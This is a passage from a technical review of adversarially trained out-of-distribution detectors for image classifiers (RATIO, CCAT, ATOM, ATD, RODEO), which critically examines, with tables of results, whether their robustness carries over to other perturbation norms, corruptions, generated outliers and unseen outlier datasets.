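| L-infinity | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% |
| L2 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% |

The classifier trained on L-infinity did better under the unfamiliar L2 attack than under L-infinity, but the L2 attack was weaker, so the result overstates how well robustness transferred. Under L1 the classifier mostly failed. A linear score with equal weights would produce this order of attack strengths only if between about 280 and 400 pixel values carried all the weight. The L2-trained classifier shows the opposite pattern, with L-infinity the most damaging attack, as expected from a more evenly spread gradient.

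### RATIO, a detector trained under L2

RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution) is the main example of a detector trained under L2. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined ordinary adversarial training on ID images with ACET's training on attacked outliers. For CIFAR-10, training used L2 budgets of 1.0 for outliers and 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images, depending on the version. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

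To test detection, they attacked only the OOD images, at the training radius of 1.0, with 100 steps and five random restarts of a stronger variant of PGD. The outlier score was the plain softmax score. The AUROCs are averages over six test datasets:

| Method | Images attacked in training | Clean | OOD attacked, L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | none | 0.965 | 0.087 |
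| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | ID | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| ACET | outliers | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| RATIO, ID radius 0.25 | both | 0.950 | 0.843 |

The methods rank much as they did under L-infinity, and training on attacked outliers again helps a great deal. RATIO's small lead over ACET is hard to interpret because ACET used a smaller network, as it did not train properly on the larger one that RATIO used.

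RATIO's averages are inflated because two of the six test datasets consist of noise. On the four datasets of real images, its average AUROC under attack was about 0.79. The difference is more serious with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where the same version of RATIO averaged 0.545 over all six datasets but only about 0.41 on the four with real images, which is worse than chance. Uniform noise, with an AUROC of 0.975, raised the six-dataset average.

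These results show that adversarial outlier training can work in L2, but they do not measure transfer between norms, because the detection tests used the same norm and radius as the training. Augustin and colleagues did make an L-infinity attack at 8/255, but on the classifier's labels. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.0 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% |
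| ACET | 52.7% | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| RATIO, ID radius 0.5 | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% |

Adding attacked outliers to adversarial training improved accuracy under the norm not used in training by about seven points. ACET also gave ID images some protection, even though it never attacks them in training, whereas ordinary training and outlier exposure both had zero accuracy against the L-infinity attack. None of this establishes robust detection, because a network can still label a horse correctly while its confidence drops far enough for the detector to reject the image.

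The table also allows a rough comparison of attack strength across norms. The L-infinity attack did slightly more damage than an L2 attack of 1.0 and far more than one of 0.5. If detection scores respond similarly, an L2 test at 128/255 (about 0.5) is much milder than the usual L-infinity test.

A direct comparison between RATIO and the L-infinity detectors would help, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues left RATIO out of their experiments. They used ALOE to represent both methods because the two have the same objective, and they considered only the L-infinity norm.

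### Rejecting perturbed images by their low confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) was designed to generalize across norms. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that ordinary adversarial training does not generalize this way because it requires a confident, correct prediction everywhere in the ball around each training image. That requirement can't sensibly be extended outside the ball, since confidence has to fall somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog. A uniform prediction, however, makes sense almost anywhere far from the training data.

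CCAT therefore trains the network to become uncertain as an image is perturbed. In each batch, half the images are clean and keep their usual labels. For the other half, an L-infinity attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, and the training target becomes

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10},$$

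where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $\mathbf 1/K$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ classes. At half the budget $\lambda$ is already about 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. At test time the system rejects any image whose confidence falls below a threshold, set to accept 99% of the clean images that it classifies correctly.

Stutz and colleagues measured the error rate among images that pass the confidence threshold when an attacker tries to produce a wrong label with high confidence. They applied the same rejection rule to models trained with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. The CIFAR-10 error rates include an L0 attack, whose budget limits how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes.

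| Training | L-infinity, 0.03 (used in training) | L-infinity, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 | L0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, half the batch clean | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TRADES | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |
| CCAT | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

On these figures, CCAT generalizes far better to other norms than to a larger budget in its own norm. It does better throughout on house numbers, where its error was 39.1% under the training attack, 53.1% at twice the budget, 29.0% under L2, 31.7% under L1 and 3.5% under L0. Ordinary adversarial training had errors of 88% or more at the doubled budget and under L2 and L1.

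But the L2 figures for CCAT cannot be the true worst case. The corners of an L-infinity cube of radius 0.03 are at an L2 distance of 1.66 from its centre, so an L2 ball of radius 2 contains the whole cube. The L2 attacker could therefore use every perturbation that succeeded within the L-infinity budget, and the error should have been at least as high. Instead, the measured error fell from 68.4% under L-infinity to 52.2% under L2 on CIFAR-10, and from 39.1% to 29.0% on house numbers. The error rate leaves out images that the system rejects however the attacker perturbs them, which could account for several percentage points but not for gaps this large. The L2 attacks must have missed many perturbations that the L-infinity attacks found.

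Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES do not show this anomaly, so the comparison under L2 favours CCAT. CCAT is evidently hard to attack. On house numbers, the best single run of an L-infinity attack produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs pooled produced 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training the two figures were closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT may still generalize better than its rivals, but by less than the table shows. The same check cannot be made for L1 and L0, because neither of those sets contains the L-infinity cube.

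CCAT is also only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution detection. It mainly detects adversarial ID images, and rejecting one counts as a success, whereas a robust OOD detector is supposed to accept it. In their survey, Karunanayake and colleagues separate these goals, using "robust OOD detection" only for defences against attacks on the detector and "unified robustness" for methods that handle both ordinary OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier. An attacker could probably make CCAT reject genuine ID images easily, since the network is trained to lower its confidence under small perturbations.

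One of the experiments did use OOD inputs. Stutz and colleagues started from images of uniform random noise and searched within an L-infinity budget of 0.03 for images that the model would classify with high confidence. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the CCAT model accepted none of the resulting images, while a model trained with ordinary adversarial training accepted 75%. CCAT clearly succeeded on this test, but noise is much easier to distinguish from the ID photographs than other photographs are, and the attack used the same norm as training.

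Stutz and colleagues' argument about extrapolation may still matter for detectors. ACET, ALOE and RATIO all train the network to give uniform predictions around outliers, the behaviour that Stutz and colleagues expect to extend beyond the training ball. If they are right, robustness should carry over to new norms more easily on OOD images than on ID images, where the network has to stay confident. Augustin and colleagues found that as the L2 radius around outliers grew, confidence rose more slowly with RATIO than with ordinary adversarial training, which is at least compatible with this. Attacking the same detector in several norms, on ID and OOD images separately, would test the idea directly.

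### Whether one network can resist several norms

Even training on two norms cannot make a model robust to both in some settings, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their example is a two-class problem with one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label but mostly noise.

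Suppose a classifier sees one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones. Each weak feature has an average of 0.036 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, and their sum predicts the label with about 98% accuracy. An L-infinity attack of size 0.072 can reverse the average of every weak feature, so a classifier robust to that attack has to rely on the strong feature. But an L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature. That attack hardly affects the sum of the weak features, because cancelling the sum typically takes a total change of about 111. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, so none does better than always guessing the same label.

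The conflict between norms is much milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. Classifiers trained and tested on a single norm reached 71.0% accuracy for L-infinity and 66.2% for L1. When the attacker could choose either norm, the L-infinity classifier correctly classified only 16.4% of images, but a classifier trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached 61.1%. If the norms did not conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, about five percentage points higher.

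Mixing the two kinds of perturbation made attacks only slightly stronger. In a linear model, an attacker who spends a share $\beta$ of the budget on L-infinity and the rest on L1 lowers the score by a weighted average of the two individual drops, which cannot exceed the larger one. The same classifier's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0% under such mixtures.

Maini and colleagues improved the training attack with multi steepest descent, which at every step tries a move in each of the three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting classifier kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three norms, compared with 15.6% for the classifier trained on L-infinity alone, and its accuracy under the L-infinity attack was only 2.7 points lower. But its robustness did not carry over well to budgets larger than those used in training. Stutz and colleagues attacked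 it with an L2 budget of 2 instead of 0.5 and an L1 budget of 24 instead of 12, and its error rates were 88.5% and 68.6%, respectively, even though it could reject inputs.

It remains unclear which single norm is best for training. Tramèr and Boneh found that L1 training carried over well to L-infinity, with 53.4% accuracy, but Maini and colleagues found that their L1-trained classifier had almost no robustness to any norm. It resisted the gradient-based L1 attack but failed against gradient-free attacks, which suggests that training had hidden the useful gradients without removing the weakness.

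Tramèr and Boneh traced a similar failure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to thresholding. A network trained on L-infinity learned filters that ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, which gives PGD no direction to move in. Training on all three norms did not fix this, and accuracy against gradient-free attacks was only about 50%. An L2 test could overstate the robustness of a detector trained under L-infinity for the same reason, although thresholding works especially well on MNIST because most of its pixels are black.

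Attacks also differ in ways other than their norm. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each attack as a separate data distribution, so "out-of-distribution" in the title refers to attacks missing from training, not to outlier images. To show that attacks leave different traces, they trained a network to classify inputs into nine kinds, most of them attacked. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The traces differed even between attacks with the same norm and budget.

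A defence based on risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes variance in the loss across the training attacks, which discourages the network from neglecting the hardest attack to do well on average. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against the worst of several attacks not used in training from 16.9% to 27.9%, but reduced clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8%. Without the penalty, training on several attacks did no better on unseen ones than training on L-infinity PGD alone.

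*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* found that training a detector on an attack called Jitter also helped against other attacks. Transfer between attack algorithms does not imply transfer between norms, because two algorithms can search the same norm ball.

### What carries over from classifiers to detectors

The geometry applies directly to detectors because it concerns only how far a perturbation can move a score. The trade-offs measured on classifiers apply only by analogy, because a classifier has to keep its ten classes apart under attack, while a detector has to keep a set of ID images ranked below a set of outliers, and the two sets may respond differently to a change of norm. No one has shown that multi steepest descent or REx would improve detection if applied to the outlier term.

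It is difficult to choose a fair budget for a cross-norm test of a detector. An L2 attack is certain to be at least as strong as an L-infinity attack of 8/255 only from a radius of 1.74, where the L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity cube. But Augustin and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, L2 perturbations of 1.0 against a robust network can already add visible features of the target class, and they question whether robustness should be required beyond that radius. If an attack adds a cat's ears to a picture of a building, the detector is not clearly wrong to become less sure that the image is an outlier. A test at a single L2 radius can therefore be too easy or partly unfair. Results at several radii, alongside the L-infinity result for the same detector and test data, would be much more informative.

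## Does it help against corruptions and other changes that no norm bounds?

Fog, blur and rotation can change an image far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. Brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range changes every pixel value by about 25/255, three times the standard L-infinity budget. Shifting it sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along any sharp edge.

A large change does not necessarily do much damage, though, because weather does not systematically change pixels in the direction that most affects the detector's score. For example, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 lowers the earlier linear score by 0.96. If the score's 3,072 weights of size 0.01 have random signs, brightening every pixel value by 0.1 typically changes it by only about 0.06, because the effects mostly cancel. Real corruptions can do more harm, since blur and fog also remove detail that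 the detector relies on, and an attacker can try many corruptions and keep the most damaging.

### ATOM's corruption tests

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker that choice, using the 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image described earlier, and in a combined test they added PGD at 8/255. The ID images stayed clean. During training they only cropped and flipped the outliers, so corruptions were new to every detector. These are the FPRs at 95% TPR, averaged over six test datasets:

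| ID data | Detector | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | Corruption | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% | 56.25% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28% | 74.45% | 66.93% | 96.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.21% | 100.00% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93% | 76.27% | 99.53% | 99.71% |
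| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 38.72% | 93.15% | 93.44% |
| House numbers | Outlier exposure | 0.60% | 69.36% | 23.44% | 99.65% |
| House numbers | ACET | 0.49% | 29.33% | 17.03% | 99.85% |
| House numbers | ATOM | 0.07% | 7.02% | 5.47% | 96.33% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that ATOM generalizes to unseen attacks is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, corruption did little more damage than the attack ATOM was trained against. On CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 93% of corrupted outliers, close to the 95% that random guessing would accept. It had accepted only 39% under the L-infinity attack, so most of that robustness did not extend to corruptions. Its AUROC of 0.720 shows that it still ranked many of the corrupted outliers correctly.

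The house-number results are odder, because ATOM resisted each kind of change separately but not the two together. The reason could be that their effects add up. If an outlier scores 10 points above the threshold and each change can lower the score by 7, neither change alone brings it below the threshold, but both together do.

Even the combined attack is not a true worst case, because it selects one corruption before running PGD, and that corruption may be a poor starting point. On one dataset of resized scenes, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ATOM's FPR was 52.76% under PGD alone but 50.33% under the combined attack. With 100 steps and five restarts, the combined attack raised ATOM's average FPR on CIFAR-10 from 38.89% to 42.86%. Running PGD on all 75 versions would probably raise it further.

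### How much of this comes from adversarial training?

ATOM combines adversarial training with outlier mining, which selects training outliers that the current network finds relatively hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn, with these FPRs on CIFAR-10:

| Training | L-infinity, 8/255 | Corruption | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, random outliers | 44.31% | 42.28% | 65.17% |
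| Mining, no adversarial training | 99.90% | 30.58% | 99.99% |
| Both (ATOM) | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |

Mining accounts for much of the resistance to corruption. Adding it to adversarial training lowered the corruption FPR by 17 points, while adding adversarial training to mining lowered it by only five. Even that five-point drop is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once and ATOM's corruption FPR ranged from 22.71% to 41.02% when they changed only the difficulty of the selected outliers. On CIFAR-100, adding adversarial training to mining again lowered the FPR by about five points, from 98.17% to 93.15%.

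A detector can also resist corruptions without adversarial training. On house numbers, SOFL, which trains the network with several extra classes for outliers, had a corruption FPR of 3.78%, lower than ATOM's 5.47%. But SOFL failed almost completely under the combined attack, as mining alone did on CIFAR-10.

Comparing ACET with plain outlier exposure isolates the effect of adversarial training fairly well, since both train the network towards uniform predictions on randomly chosen outliers, though they also differ in batch size and the weight on the outlier loss. In the main experiment, ACET did worse than outlier exposure on corrupted CIFAR-10 outliers. On a different network, a WideResNet, ACET did better, with 35.78% against 56.00% for outlier exposure (lower is better).

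Chen and colleagues also retrained the detectors using crops of downsized ImageNet photographs as outliers. Those results separate two effects that are easy to confuse:

| ID data | Detector | L-infinity, 8/255 | Corruption | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 91.30% | 49.84% | 98.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 17.10% | 53.85% | 55.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 7.46% | 16.17% | 18.35% |
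| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 96.27% | 86.83% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 26.23% | 81.63% | 81.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 18.32% | 57.79% | 58.49% |

On CIFAR-10, ACET's adversarial training helped greatly against the L-infinity attack but hardly at all against corruption. But adding PGD to corrupted images raised ACET's FPR by barely a percentage point, while it raised that of outlier exposure from 50% to 99%. Adversarial training had evidently made the score hard to change with small perturbations even around foggy or blurred images, which the network had never seen in training.

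This local robustness depends heavily on the training outliers. With the ImageNet crops as training outliers, ATOM's combined FPR on house numbers was 7.30%, compared with 96.33% in the main experiment. Combining the two kinds of change therefore does not necessarily cause the collapse seen in the main experiment.

### When the ordinary images are corrupted too

A camera in fog blurs everything it sees, including the objects that the classifier knows. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* therefore applied corruptions to both ID and OOD images, one type at a time, and averaged the AUROC over 15 types instead of keeping the worst. The comparison included four adversarially trained detectors: ATOM, ALOE, ATD and a newer one called RODEO. It also included ordinary detectors such as VOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, and CSI, which uses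 self-supervised learning. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Adversarial training | Clean | Corrupted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | no | 0.879 | 0.725 |
| CSI | no | 0.922 | 0.681 |
| ATOM | yes | 0.942 | 0.707 |
| ALOE | yes | 0.788 | 0.715 |
| ATD | yes | 0.820 | 0.737 |
| RODEO | yes | 0.756 | 0.710 |

Adversarial training gave these detectors no visible advantage under corruption. ALOE, ATD and RODEO lost less than the others, between 0.046 and 0.083, but they scored lower on clean images and about the same as VOS on corrupted ones. A drop can be small because the detector's clean score was already low. With the two datasets swapped, ALOE improved from 0.436 on clean images to 0.543 on corrupted ones, and all four adversarially trained detectors finished between 0.515 and 0.559, close to chance.

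Scores differ widely between corruptions, which the average doesn't show. In the first pairing, the four adversarially trained detectors scored between 0.540 and 0.595 when the contrast changed, but between 0.795 and 0.829 after JPEG compression. CATEX, a detector without adversarial training, had much the same pattern, with 0.540 and 0.824. On Gaussian noise, the four scored only 0.545 to 0.592, below CATEX's 0.624, although this might seem the corruption most like an adversarial perturbation because it changes each pixel value independently.

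These results do not contradict ATOM's AUROC of 0.953 in its own corruption test on CIFAR-10. The OOD images in that test came from six datasets that mostly look quite unlike CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD dataset. The two tests also differ in which images are corrupted. In the ATOM test all the ID images are clean, so a detector that gave every corrupted image the highest possible outlier score would be perfect. If the ID images were corrupted too, the same detector would score exactly 0.5. On the other hand, averaging over corruptions is more lenient than keeping the worst of 75. Karunanayake and colleagues similarly object that another detector's corruption test measures average rather than worst-case performance.

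*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also tests with corruption on both sides, applying the same 15 types to ID and OOD images at the highest severity. *DisCoPatch* (2025) instead counts corrupted ImageNet photographs as outliers, and its detector had an average AUROC of 0.998 for Gaussian noise and 0.818 for JPEG compression. A detector this sensitive to noise could be at a disadvantage when both ID and OOD images are corrupted, so a claim that a detector handles corruptions well means little unless it specifies whether corrupted ID images count as outliers.

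Outlier exposure may itself make corrupted ID images harder to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection of new classes but reduced a classifier's average accuracy across 15 corruptions. A similar effect could partly explain why ATOM, which trains on many outliers but never on attacked ID images, lost 0.235 AUROC in the two-sided test. This is only a possibility, because the accuracy result concerns labels rather than outlier scores.

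### Rotated, recoloured and generated outliers

Corruption tests use a short, fixed list of changes. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, instead searched continuous ranges of change for the outliers that a detector scored as most like ID images. Their method, EvG (evaluation via generation), uses only the detector's scores. It takes a random walk through the possible changes, favouring steps that lower the outlier score but sometimes accepting others to avoid getting stuck. It then keeps the lowest-scoring image found.

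They searched three kinds of change. Geometric changes included rotations of up to 45 degrees, shifts of up to 10 pixels in a 32-pixel image, scaling and shearing. Colour changes adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For the third kind, they trained an image generator on the test OOD dataset and searched its 64-dimensional input space, so the attacker could produce new house numbers or faces. A tilted house number is still not a CIFAR-10 object, so the outliers remain outliers however large the change.

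The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, first for house numbers and then for faces. ROWL trains on attacked ID images and attacked outliers, and CSI has no adversarial training.

| Detector | Clean | L-infinity, 0.01 | Geometric | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.566 / 0.593 | 0.751 / 0.678 | 0.953 / 0.916 | 0.620 / 0.736 |
| ACET | 0.966 / 0.986 | 0.905 / 0.952 | 0.753 / 0.593 | 0.868 / 0.904 | 0.425 / 0.631 |
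| ROWL | 0.997 / 0.991 | 0.875 / 0.809 | 0.675 / 0.374 | 0.969 / 0.933 | 0.659 / 0.559 |
| ATOM | 0.996 / 0.998 | 0.992 / 0.992 | 0.908 / 0.867 | 0.974 / 0.976 | 0.616 / 0.771 |
| CSI | 0.998 / 0.890 | 0.630 / 0.463 | 0.940 / 0.892 | 0.992 / 0.855 | 0.893 / 0.484 |

ACET was far more robust than outlier exposure to the L-infinity attack, though the attack was mild, with a budget of about 2.6/255 and no access to gradients. ACET was no better than outlier exposure against the other changes, and mostly worse. ROWL did worse than chance on geometrically altered faces. GOOD, a detector trained to give provably low confidence within a small L-infinity ball, fell from 0.943 on clean house numbers to 0.565 on geometrically altered ones. Yoon and colleagues conclude that robustness under one threat model need not improve robustness under others, and the results in the table support this.

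ATOM is a partial exception, since it withstood geometric and colour changes much better than outlier exposure did. The cause is uncertain because Yoon and colleagues did not test versions without mining or without adversarial training, but the corruption ablation suggests that mining accounts for a good part of the advantage. CSI did better still on geometrically altered images. Yoon and colleagues think this is probably because its training uses similar transformations, in which case the result does not show transfer to unfamiliar changes.

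ATOM had no clear advantage over plain outlier exposure against generated outliers. The most deceptive generated house number had a higher outlier score than only about 1,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so catching it would mean rejecting roughly 85% of those images. Catching the most deceptive real house number in the test set would mean rejecting 38%.

The generated test is harsher than the others because its search is not tied to a starting image and can cover everything the generator produces. Some of the resulting images looked like noise. Yoon and colleagues kept them because they were clearly not ID, but these images weaken the claim that the test measures robustness to natural variation.

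Karunanayake and colleagues' survey lists an AUROC of 69.35% for ATOM under EvG. This figure averages the two generated results, 61.6% and 77.1%, and excludes the geometric and colour tests, where ATOM scored between 86.7% and 97.6%.

The survey also describes a benchmark of about 44,000 images, some with adversarial patches that Ojaswee and colleagues made by restyling pictures of everyday objects such as cups and socks. A patch can change a limited area of an image by any amount, so a small L-infinity budget does not cover it. Detectors performed significantly worse when the patches differed from those in training, and the survey lists a detection rate of 69.59% on patched outliers.

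Recent work on robust detectors still relies mainly on norm-bounded attacks. For example, Stoica and colleagues test their detector ROSS with PGD in both directions, lowering outlier scores in one test and raising them in the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes generated images and ranks them with adversarial ones among the hardest cases, but for detectors added to an already trained classifier. Apparently no one has tested ATD or the adversarially trained detectors that followed it with a search like Yoon and colleagues', so it is unknown how well these detectors resist rotated or generated outliers.

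## Does robustness carry over to outlier datasets never seen in training?

A detector can fail on a new outlier dataset in two ways. It may miss the outliers even when they are unaltered, or it may detect the unaltered outliers but miss them under attack. The AUROC under attack doesn't show by itself which failure occurred.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the OOD images at 8/255 and measured worse-than-chance AUROCs of 0.322 for ATD and 0.485 for a vision transformer without adversarial training. Before the attack, the transformer's AUROC was 0.948, so its low score was mostly due to the attack, whereas ATD's was only 0.575, already close to chance. More robustness to perturbations would therefore have improved the transformer's score a great deal, but could not have raised ATD's above 0.575.

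### ATD, one dataset at a time

ATD trains on the food photographs, which come from Food-101, and on artificial outliers that a generator produces. ATD uses features from a HAT classifier, which trains without outliers, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the outliers added. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, first on clean images and then with the OOD images attacked at 8/255. HAT uses the OpenMax score here, and ALOE uses the plain softmax score.

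| OOD dataset | HAT | ALOE | ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.888 / 0.687 | 0.790 / 0.437 | 0.997 / 0.985 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.750 / 0.669 | 0.746 / 0.521 | 0.988 / 0.977 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.880 / 0.707 | 0.987 / 0.757 | 0.960 / 0.879 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.857 / 0.679 | 0.983 / 0.743 | 0.948 / 0.857 |
| Birds | 0.741 / 0.537 | 0.799 / 0.463 | 0.936 / 0.853 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.847 / 0.678 | 0.851 / 0.478 | 0.925 / 0.813 |
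| COIL-100 (objects) | 0.776 / 0.581 | 0.768 / 0.434 | 0.908 / 0.808 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.831 / 0.647 | 0.821 / 0.470 | 0.880 / 0.726 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.805 / 0.606 | 0.788 / 0.476 | 0.820 / 0.641 |

ATD's robustness clearly carries over to datasets it never trained on, but very unevenly. On flowers and digits, the attack barely lowers its score. On CIFAR-100, it scores only 0.035 above HAT under attack, and the two are level (0.580 and 0.579) when the attack changes the ID images instead. Training with outliers seems to have added far more robustness on flowers than on CIFAR-100, where it added hardly any.

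The set-up may partly explain two of the best results. Flowers and food are both often photographed as colourful close-ups, so the Flowers images may not be very new to ATD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used images of house numbers to decide which version of the discriminator to keep, which could have favoured one good at detecting digits.

The Birds result is also odd. CIFAR-10 has a bird class, so a photograph of a bird is arguably not an outlier by the usual definition, which is based on meaning. HAT does worst on Birds out of the nine datasets, as one would hope, but ATD's AUROC under attack is 0.316 higher than HAT's, the largest gain in the table. This suggests that ATD relies heavily on how a picture looks (perhaps its framing, background or sharpness) and less on what it shows.

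With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ATD's scores spread even more widely:

| OOD dataset | HAT | ATD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.992 / 0.988 | 0.973 / 0.959 |
| Flowers | 0.879 / 0.708 | 0.972 / 0.909 |
| LSUN | 0.826 / 0.580 | 0.892 / 0.724 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.662 / 0.389 | 0.737 / 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.540 / 0.291 | 0.575 / 0.322 |

HAT uses a distance-based score in this table. CIFAR-10 is a particularly difficult outlier set for a CIFAR-100 detector because its cars and trucks resemble CIFAR-100 classes such as buses and pickup trucks.

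### The same push from different starting points

The attack lowers ATD's AUROC the most on the datasets that ATD separates worst on clean inputs. A simple model can explain this, and can be used to estimate roughly how far the attack moves the scores on each dataset.

Suppose that the outlier scores of ID and OOD images both follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the OOD average is higher by $d$. Then

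$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt 2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Call $z$ the separation. It is 0 for a detector at chance and about 1.6 for an AUROC of 0.95. An attack that lowers every OOD score by $\Delta$ reduces $z$ by $\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt2)$, whatever its starting value. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it is enough if some rescaling of the scores comes close.

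Applied to ATD's results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the formula gives:

| OOD dataset | Clean AUROC | Clean separation | Attacked AUROC | Attacked separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.997 | 2.75 | 0.985 | 2.17 |
| LSUN | 0.960 | 1.75 | 0.879 | 1.17 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.880 | 1.17 | 0.726 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.820 | 0.92 | 0.641 | 0.36 |

The attack lowered AUROC by 0.012 on Flowers and by 0.179 on CIFAR-100, yet it reduced the separation by between 0.55 and 0.58 on all four datasets. Moving two bell curves slightly closer changes the order of more pairs when the curves already overlap a good deal than when they hardly overlap. The reductions in separation on the other datasets are similar, from 0.46 to 0.56, except on MNIST, where the reduction is only 0.26. Attacking both ID and OOD images reduces the separation by between 1.2 and 1.3 on the four datasets in the table,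 about twice as much, as expected.

On this reading, ATD's resistance to small perturbations does carry over to outliers that resemble the ID data. What fails to carry over is its ability to tell the clean images apart. HAT's separation falls by about as much as ATD's, between 0.55 and 0.73 everywhere except on MNIST. So training on attacked outliers doesn't seem to have made ATD's scores much harder to move than those of the classifier underneath it. It mostly widened the gap that an attacker has to close, and it did so on the easier datasets. (HAT faced fewer attack steps than ATD, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that ten were enough for it.)

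ALOE shows both kinds of failure. Its separation falls by 0.9 to 1.1 on most photographic datasets, nearly twice as much as ATD's, and its clean AUROC is mostly between 0.77 and 0.85. As a result, its AUROC under attack is below 0.5 on Places365, Birds, Flowers, COIL-100, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100.

ALOE does much better on LSUN and iSUN, even though the attack reduces the separation there by about 1.5, more than anywhere else. It keeps an AUROC of 0.757 on LSUN only because its clean AUROC is 0.987. The subject of the images can hardly explain that high clean AUROC, since Places365 also consists of scenes and ALOE's clean AUROC there is 0.851. Shrinking the LSUN and iSUN images to CIFAR-10's size may have left traces that the network learned to detect. If so, the high AUROC would be weak evidence that ALOE can detect scenes from another source.

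### What an average over datasets hides

ATD's headline AUROC of 0.862 with OOD images attacked is an average over eight datasets that excludes CIFAR-100, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues report separately. The average for TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 alone would be about 0.68. With both ID and OOD images attacked, the headline average is 0.693, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.380, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

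The same thing happened with RODEO, a later detector that generates its own training outliers to resemble the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, report an AUROC of 0.932 on clean images and 0.695 when both ID and outlier images are attacked. The table caption gives CIFAR-100 as the outlier dataset, but according to the text, the figures are averages over several datasets, including MNIST and Flowers. Against CIFAR-100 alone, *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* reports that RODEO scores 0.756 on clean images and 0.378 under attack. That paper attributes the higher figures in earlier work partly to the inclusion of MNIST.

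Its results for three adversarially trained detectors, with ID and OOD images both attacked at 8/255, are as follows (clean first, then attacked):

| ID data | OOD data | ALOE | ATD | RODEO |
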